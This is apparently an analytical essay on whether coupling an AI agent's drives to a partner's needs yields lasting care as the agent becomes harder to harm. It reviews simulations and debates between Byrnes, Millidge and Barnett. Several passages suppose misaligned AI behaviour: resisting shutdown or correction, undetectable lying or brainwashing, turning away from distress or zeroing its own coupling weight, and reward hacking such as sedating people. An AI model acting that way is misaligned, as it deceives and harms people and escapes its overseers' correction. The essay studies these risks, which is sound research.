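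The method depends on the two agents showing their needs in the same way. A robot that learned what a low battery looks like from its own display would not be able to recognize a patient's grief that way. People also hide pain, and some fake it to get money, whereas neither agent in these experiments could mislead the other.

### A smaller version that can be taken apart

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (April 2026), Sanyal, an independent engineer, tested the same distinction in a much simpler system. His agent predicts the results of its possible actions, scores them by its own internal state and does not learn, so he could calculate its choices exactly and disconnect one part at a time.

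In his one-step version of food sharing, the agent switched from eating to passing when the weight on the partner's need reached about 0.91. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world, a weight just over 0.1 should be enough to make passing food to a hungry Partner worthwhile, counting only the next step. The weight needed therefore depends heavily on the situation, and neither paper gives a principle for choosing it.

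Sanyal also had the agent carry food along a corridor to its partner. Disconnecting the coupling stopped the agent from helping, as did feeding it a false signal of the partner's energy. The agent still helped after a sham disconnection that left the coupling working. When it helped, it finished with 0.605 units of energy instead of 0.745, and its partner finished with 0.27 instead of 0.02.

Coupling did not always lead the agent to help. When energy use was low, the agent helped at every weight from 0.25 to 1. When moving and staying alive used more energy and food provided less, it did not help at any weight tested. So a machine might count a person's need as its own and still fail to act when conditions are harsh.

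Sanyal acknowledges that in his design, the partner's state cannot affect the agent's choice without coupling. The failure to help is therefore built in, and the experiment mainly confirms how the mechanism works.

He also argues that coupling differs from rewarding an agent for its partner's welfare, because the partner's state enters through the agent's own regulation. But his agent tries to keep low, among other quantities, the combined distress of itself and its partner, so the partner's welfare does count directly in the score. This is even clearer in Yoshida and Man's formula. With *w* at 0.5, the agent receives its own reward plus half of what its partner would earn for the same change in energy. In effect, the agent values its partner because the designers specified it, not because the agent is itself vulnerable.

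### Could vulnerability create the link by itself?

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, again including Damasio, go further in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They argue that an agent that can be damaged or destroyed needs to keep many options open, and they use "empowerment" to mean its ability to influence its future. Other agents can increase or reduce those options, so an agent that plans far ahead has reason to keep helpful agents alive and able to act. It may eventually treat reliable partners almost as parts of itself.

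This would explain how vulnerable agents could come to help a partner without anyone adding the partner's drive to theirs. But the explanation starts from the partner's usefulness. A care robot that depends on an engineer for repairs would have a reason to look after the engineer, but much less reason to look after a bedridden patient who can do nothing for it. The paper does not demonstrate the further step its argument depends on, from valuing a useful partner to valuing someone for their own sake.

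The experiments it cites do not fill the gap. In Yoshida and Man's work, helping appeared only after the designers added the coupling. In another experiment, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a simulated pet could move more freely. It did so when the designers had chosen to include the pet's states in what the agent represented.

The paper also accepts that an agent motivated to survive might resist being switched off or corrected. It suggests that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction more readily because they share people's priorities. No experiment has tested this, and nobody tries to switch an agent off in the simulations. A machine that values its own survival could share most of a hospital's priorities and still object to being switched off.

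### Doubts about artificial vulnerability

Some critics doubt that a machine can be vulnerable in the way concern requires. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a robotic body would not give AI feelings. Living things fall apart unless energy and matter constantly flow through them, while a robot can be switched off for a year and then restarted.

If this is right, Man and Damasio may not get the artificial feelings they hope for. The coupling results are less affected, because an agent can act on a number called drive whether or not it feels anything. But a coupled machine without feelings would still lack what the group says today's AI is missing. It would meet only Damasio's requirement that it behave as if harm to others were harm to itself.

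If a machine did have feelings, it might suffer. *Artificial consciousness*, a review that discusses Man and Damasio's proposal, reports a call for a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050 because of this risk. A robot that truly felt its patients' pain as well as its own could suffer a great deal in a busy hospital.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) agrees that shared vulnerability gives rise to ethical constraints but concludes that a non-biological superintelligence would lack those constraints. It therefore recommends treating it as a powerful tool to control rather than trying to make it care.

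The simulations are also far removed from current AI. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) propose that models that process both text and images be given internal states that need regulating. They cite the coupling result as a reason to expect safer behaviour, but say that nobody had yet given a model such states in the biological sense.

In the simulations, one number describes everything a partner needs, and food always improves it when it is low. No single number measures a person's welfare. A care robot coupled to signs of distress might reduce them faster by sedating a grieving widow than by sitting with her.

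Yoshida and Man also kept the weight at 0.5 and never made an agent harder to harm after it had learned to help, so their results cannot show whether it would keep helping.

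## What happens to that concern as the machine becomes less vulnerable

The calculations in this section extend Yoshida and Man's published numbers to cases they did not simulate, to work out whether some agents would keep helping once they could no longer go hungry.

Whether the machine stays concerned as it becomes less vulnerable depends on why it is concerned. If designers have built in a fixed link between the machine and its partner's state, the concern survives and helping becomes easier. If the machine helps people only because it needs them, it stops when it no longer does. The outcome is less certain if its concern varies with how important someone seems, or if it learned to recognize need from its own experience.

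### How a machine becomes harder to harm

Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a loop in which an agent's condition affects its ability to look after that condition. A person with flu may be too weak to cook, which makes recovery harder. In the simulated two-dimensional field, an agent with very low energy cannot move to fetch food.

This loop is much weaker in the food-sharing world, where a hungry Possessor can eat as easily as a well-fed one. Coupled agents still learned to help there, so even in the original experiments helping did not require much vulnerability of this kind.

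Greater capability could break the loop in several ways. A care robot that backs up its software every night loses at most a day's memory if it falls down the stairs. Spare resources also make a machine less vulnerable. In the row of five positions, an agent that used a tenth as much energy would last ten times as long without food. A robot may also need people less, for example because another robot can replace its worn motors.

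More capable machines are not always less vulnerable. Ten thousand copies of a program can share a single fault or depend on the same power station. A robot that hospital staff trust with the drug cabinet is a more attractive target for thieves than one that carries laundry. A system with a five-year plan loses more when someone switches it off than one that answers one question at a time.

Vulnerability and dependence on people can also fall at different rates. A robot that other robots repair no longer needs a human engineer, but its battery still runs out every evening.

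### A link that the designers have fixed

In the food-sharing world, going from low to high energy is worth 2.94 to an agent. With a coupling weight of 0.5, feeding a hungry partner is worth half that, 1.47.

When a well-fed agent passes food, it also takes on the 10% risk of going hungry, an average loss of 0.29 that it would avoid by eating. The table compares the two actions, counting only their effect on the next step.

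| Agent | Partner | Value of eating | Value of passing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 2.94 | 1.47 | Eat |
| Well fed | Hungry | 0.29 | 1.47 | Pass |
| Well fed | Well fed | 0.29 | 0.15 | Eat |
| Cannot go hungry | Hungry | 0 | 1.47 | Pass |
| Cannot go hungry | Well fed | 0 | 0.15 | Pass |

A hungry agent feeds itself before its partner. An agent that cannot go hungry never has to make that choice, so it always feeds a hungry partner, and it also feeds a well-fed one as a precaution. Its concern persists because the formula adds half of the partner's drive regardless of the agent's own state.

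The safer agent helps more often, but it doesn't care more, since its concern for others still has a weight of 0.5. It resembles a donor who earns $200,000 a year, for whom giving $50 is a small sacrifice.

This result is good news for keeping coupled machines helpful, but it weakens the case for making them vulnerable. If the coupling produces the help, an agent with the same coupling and no needs of its own would help more reliably. There would have to be another reason to make the machine vulnerable, such as teaching it what need is like.

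Concern for people that lasts can also do harm if it is directed at the wrong thing. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that a very powerful machine rewarded only for people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin drips. A weak machine with the same motive could do little more than bring people food and company, but only because it would have no means of forcing the drips on them.

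### Help that depends on needing people

Suppose a care robot loses 1 unit of value by helping its engineer, and would gain 20 units from her help if it broke down. If it has a 10% chance of needing her, keeping her well and willing to help is worth 2 units on average, so the robot gains more than it loses by helping her. Then the hospital buys a second robot that can do most repairs, and the chance that the first robot will need her falls to 2%. Her help is now worth 0.4 units on average, so a robot that considers only its own interests stops helping her.

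Byrnes makes a similar point about people in the discussion of his post *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). He argues that someone who is kind only because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does, whereas someone who finds another person's happiness rewarding in itself will not. He doubts that self-interested habits turn into lasting concern. He notes that he never drove a car as a child, because it was illegal and dangerous, but started without hesitation when he was old enough.

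Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same discussion, thinks that some self-interested habits do last. He argues that in societies with working laws, most people learn that hurting others does not benefit them and come to regard it as morally wrong too, so they don't turn on each other the moment circumstances change. He suggests that sincere moral conviction is useful because it earns trust. For example, a shopkeeper would rather leave the till with someone who thinks stealing is wrong than with someone who only thinks it is too risky at the moment.

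Byrnes replies that people also learn to wear comfortable shoes and use bookmarks, yet they give up these habits without guilt when they stop being useful. He therefore thinks an innate drive to follow the norms of people one admires, not just usefulness, turns a habit into a moral rule. Barnett accepts that only some useful habits become moral ones. He also says people will adopt different moral principles if their environment changes for long enough.

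Even on Barnett's account, concern that grew out of needing people could fade after the need ended, though it might take a long time. A machine's concern might last longer if it stopped learning after training, because nothing would then correct its habit of helping the engineer. But a machine that made a new plan each day from its current circumstances could notice within a day that it no longer needed her.

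### Sympathy that depends on how important someone seems

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024; revised preprint posted May 2026), Byrnes proposes a mechanism for human sympathy that could weaken as a person, or a machine built the same way, came to need others less.

He divides the brain into parts that learn from experience, such as the cortex, and parts whose circuits are largely innate, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate parts produce basic rewards, but they cannot understand a fact like "my colleague's father has died". Byrnes suggests that they respond to it in five steps:

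1. Innate detectors react to a face or a voice, and related thoughts can later set off the same reaction when nobody is there.
2. For a fraction of a second, the observer's attention moves away from the sensations of their own body. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is then probably the other person's.
3. A part of the brain that has learned to recognize the observer's own pleasure and displeasure picks up that feeling.
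4. If the observer regards the other person as a friend, that person's displeasure is unpleasant to the observer. If the observer regards them as an enemy, it is pleasant.
5. A brief rise in the observer's alertness on recognizing the person makes the reaction stronger or weaker.

The last step multiplies the reaction by how important the other person seems. Byrnes says he feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings because more is at stake for him. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he adds that seeing someone as unimportant reduces sympathy but doesn't eliminate it.

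This could explain why a boss responds less to a junior employee's troubles than the employee does to the boss's. The boss might like the employee and understand her well, but have little to gain or lose from their conversations. Someone can matter to us without our depending on them, though, as parents' reactions to a newborn's cry show.

Byrnes is confident about the broad division of the brain and the innate detectors, but less confident about the shift of attention away from the body. He calls his specific examples of social instincts, including this one, "much more new and speculative, and are oversimplified at best". He does not know where in the brain the signals for friend and enemy are. His account is useful here as a possible design for a machine, whether or not human brains work this way.

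In the food-sharing calculation, a multiplier of 1 means that a well-fed agent treats its hungry partner as fully important. Passing food is then worth 1.47, against a loss of 0.29 from the agent's own risk of going hungry. Halving the multiplier halves the value of passing. When the multiplier is below 0.2, that value is smaller than the loss, so the agent lets its partner go hungry.

However, the threshold falls when the agent itself becomes safer. If its chance of going hungry drops from 10% to 1%, the expected loss is only 0.03, and a multiplier above 0.02 is enough. If it cannot go hungry at all, any multiplier above zero is enough, provided that helping has no other downside for the agent.

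Helping therefore ends only if the partner's importance falls far enough relative to the agent's own risk. If the engineer's importance to the robot falls from 1 to 0.1 while its chance of running out of battery stays at 10%, the robot stops helping her, but if that chance also falls to 1%, it keeps helping. A machine is more worrying if it stops needing people before it becomes safe from other risks.

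Real help nearly always requires giving up something else, too. A robot that spends ten minutes comforting a patient can't spend them charging or carrying medicine. If those minutes are worth 0.05 to a robot that can't go hungry, it will comfort the patient only if the multiplier is above about 0.03.

Designers could avoid the problem by fixing the multiplier at 1, which turns this design back into a fixed link. A robot with 200 patients would still have to prioritize, but it could do so by need. The squared drive already does this in the row of five positions, because a meal relieves more drive in a hungrier partner, however unimportant that partner is to the helper.

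### Decency and the chance of being caught

People also treat each other well because they want approval. Byrnes thinks this desire comes from the same brain circuit as sympathy, and arises when a person sees that someone else is thinking about them. Someone who sees that a friend is happy to see her finds the friend's pleasure rewarding, and learns to want to be liked. He argues that the desire for approval can develop over time into pride in being honest or helpful.

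In his 2026 notes, he asks whether such motives would collapse if a machine became far more powerful than the people around it. The notes concern a hypothetical machine that learns much as the brain does, rather than today's language models. He presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A very capable machine could find lies nobody would ever detect, so imagining being caught would no longer hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

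The optimist answers that people often care about approval they could never win by manipulation. Some try to live in a way that Jesus, or even a cartoon character, would approve of. Byrnes says he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he will contradict people in public when he knows it will annoy them. This suggests he is protecting his view of himself as honest more than his reputation.

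The pessimist then says that such pride may need occasional contact with people who can object, and that unchecked power makes people behave badly. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly humble. Lee is only one politician, people disagree about his character, and he never had absolute power. Byrnes's observations about his own honesty also come from one person. Neither example is strong evidence of how a machine that no one could punish would behave.

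Byrnes concludes that some such motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup. He prefers to give the machine an innate dislike of confusion, hoping it will come to admire clear and honest thinkers and take pride in being one. He admits the plan sounds convoluted. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says he has "strong concerns" that a reward for approval won't work on such machines.

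One of those difficulties is deciding how long the machine should keep learning from people's reactions. Suppose nurses reward a robot for honesty, and it later discovers that comforting lies please them just as much. If it keeps learning, it may learn to lie. If its designers stop the learning early, it keeps its original sense of honesty, but that sense may no longer fit the situations it faces as its understanding of the world changes.

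### Learning what need looks like

In Yoshida and Man's last experiment, agents used their own displays to learn how to read a partner's energy. An agent that was never in need would have no examples of need to learn from.

Suppose that an agent's own energy always stays close to its set point, and that its decoder reads a starving partner's energy level of −0.8 as −0.2. Drive is the square of the energy level, so the agent would estimate its partner's drive at 0.04 instead of 0.64. If the decoder shrank every level by the same factor, the agent would underestimate the value of feeding its partner sixteenfold. It would respond to severe hunger as if it were mild, even though the coupling was as strong as ever.

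Yoshida and Man tested agents whose decoders had learned nothing and kept their random starting settings, but they did not test agents that had only known comfort. The table shows how many steps pairs of agents survived in the row of five positions, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
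| Full, raw display | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded state | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

In both full conditions, pairs with an untrained decoder survived less than half as long as pairs with a trained one. In the affective condition, where the agent couldn't observe its partner's display directly, the intervals overlap, so training may have made little difference.

Some helping seems to have remained without training. Uncoupled pairs survived about 300 to 370 steps, while all three averages for coupled pairs were at least three times as high. Yoshida and Man had not expected this, and it did not happen in the food-sharing world. They suggest it may have happened in the row of five positions because energy levels there were continuous.

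Survival times probably varied widely between runs. An interval of ±802 over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of more than 1,700 steps, which is larger than the average of 1,125. Some pairs must have survived for thousands of steps, and many others probably did little better than uncoupled pairs. One possible explanation is that a random decoder sometimes happens to give roughly the right answer, which would make a robot's response to pain too unreliable for a hospital.

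The experiment is only indirect evidence about machines that become safe from harm. An agent that experienced hunger during training and later became invulnerable could keep the decoder it had already learned. It would be like the woman who grew up hungry and still gives to food banks after being rich for 40 years. The agent is more likely to lose the ability to recognize states it no longer enters if it keeps retraining its decoder on recent, comfortable experience.

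A machine can also learn about need from others, as a surgeon can learn what waiting is like by asking her patients. Byrnes describes a method in which a machine watches many hours of video of people and forms its own concepts of their emotions, which programmers then find and label. If the method works, the machine could recognize hunger without having felt it. Byrnes leans towards this over giving the machine humanlike emotions, although he isn't sure his wider plan can do without them.

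### Whether empathy can arise by accident and last

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that a machine might come to care about others without being designed to. A learning system can't experience every situation in advance, so it has to predict how rewarding a new one will be from similar ones it has known. If it represents another's pain in much the same way as its own, it may predict that the other's pain is bad too. Strictly speaking, this is an error, because the other's pain doesn't hurt the system, but it would produce a basic form of empathy.

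Byrnes replies that the system would soon correct the error. Someone who likes tofu may expect to like feta, which looks similar, but only until the first bite. Similarly, a child who likes being hugged may at first enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but will learn that watching brings none of the same sensations. If the system at first expects a reward of 1 when another agent eats, but receives nothing and lowers its expectation by a fifth each time, it will expect about 0.1 after ten meals. Byrnes therefore thinks lasting human empathy must depend on some evolved mechanism that prevents this correction.

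Millidge answers that people do lose some empathy with experience, for example when they get used to violent scenes. He agrees that empathy would probably disappear if training pushed strongly against it. He sees it as a starting point that designers could strengthen, not a complete way to make machines safe.

This accidental empathy should weaken further as the machine becomes less vulnerable. Millidge predicts that it depends on similarity, and notes that an advanced AI spread across a data centre would differ greatly from a person with one small brain that nobody can copy. A system that restores itself from a backup may represent the loss of one copy very differently from a patient's death, so any concern about the first may not carry over to the second. On Byrnes's account, the empathy would disappear even if the machine stayed as fragile as a person.

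Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents fit Byrnes's view, since they could observe a hungry partner but did not learn to help it. They are a weak test of Millidge's theory, though, because their small networks received their own and their partner's energy levels as separate inputs, and nothing encouraged them to represent the two in the same way. A system that had learned a single concept of hunger from millions of books might behave differently, at least at first.

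### Looking away from distress

Sympathy can also give people a reason not to help. If someone else's suffering is unpleasant to watch, a person can feel better by relieving it or by thinking about something else. Byrnes writes that people may also decide that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, not fully human or doing fine. He finds it easier to explain why people look away than why they sometimes keep paying attention. His suggestions for why they keep paying attention include the pleasure of seeing oneself as compassionate, anxiety that keeps bringing the problem back to mind, and love.

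A coupled machine would have the same incentive. It could lower its drive by feeding a hungry partner, but if it treated any partner out of view as well fed, it could also lower its drive by turning its camera away, which would use no food. If it could edit its own program, it could remove the discomfort permanently by setting the coupling weight to zero.

Yoshida and Man's agents could do neither, but a more capable machine might be able to do both. A link that is fixed by design may therefore not stay that way.

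Whether the machine would disconnect depends on how it judges its plans. If it judges them by how hungry its partner will be, it would reject disconnecting because the partner would starve, but if it judges them by how low its own drive will read, it would favor disconnecting. Designers would need to know which kind of machine their training had produced, but the two would behave identically as long as neither could disconnect.

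Needing people can give a machine a reason to pay attention to them. A robot that depends on its engineer has to notice signs that she is about to resign. One reader of *Against empathy-by-default* points out that ignoring someone who has no power has almost no consequences. As a machine grows safer, it could therefore lose its practical reasons to keep watching people, and this could weaken even a fixed link. Byrnes suggests making attention to people rewarding in itself, so that the machine has a reason to watch them even when it doesn't need them.

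### Whether the human findings apply to machines

The human experiments are weak evidence about machines, both because many failed to replicate and because several explanations of the effect in people depend on conditions that may not apply to a machine. A department head with 60 nurses may overlook one of them for lack of time, but a hospital could run 60 copies of a program and assign one to each nurse. If natural selection made leaders selfish once they gained power, a machine would not inherit that tendency in the same way. Byrnes warns that human drives work in people who grew up with a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine. Designers could also leave out some drives, and Byrnes would omit the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering.

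Other parts of the explanation for why empathy declines with power in humans could apply to anything that pursues goals. If watching people takes resources and a machine does it only because it needs something from them, it has less reason to watch them once it no longer needs anything. This follows from how the machine chooses its actions and doesn't depend on human psychology.

Language models could also pick up human patterns from their training text. An experimenter could tell a model that it is a hospital director or a temporary porter, then ask it to divide some money or answer a distressed colleague. If the model were less generous as a director, that would show that the role affected its answers, but it wouldn't show an effect of vulnerability, because neither instruction makes the model harder to switch off. The model might be reproducing how novels and newspapers portray directors,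 much as participants in a power experiment may act out what they think the researcher wants to see. Such a result would also not be very surprising, since Lulla found it easy to prompt models into callous personas.

A better test would start with agents like Yoshida and Man's after they have learned to share food. Researchers could lower the Possessor's chance of going hungry from 10% to 1% and then to zero, let it keep learning, and count how often it feeds its partner. If its link to the partner is fixed, the Possessor should feed it at least as often as before. They could then repeat the test with agents that can switch off their view of the partner, to see whether they keep watching once they can no longer go hungry.
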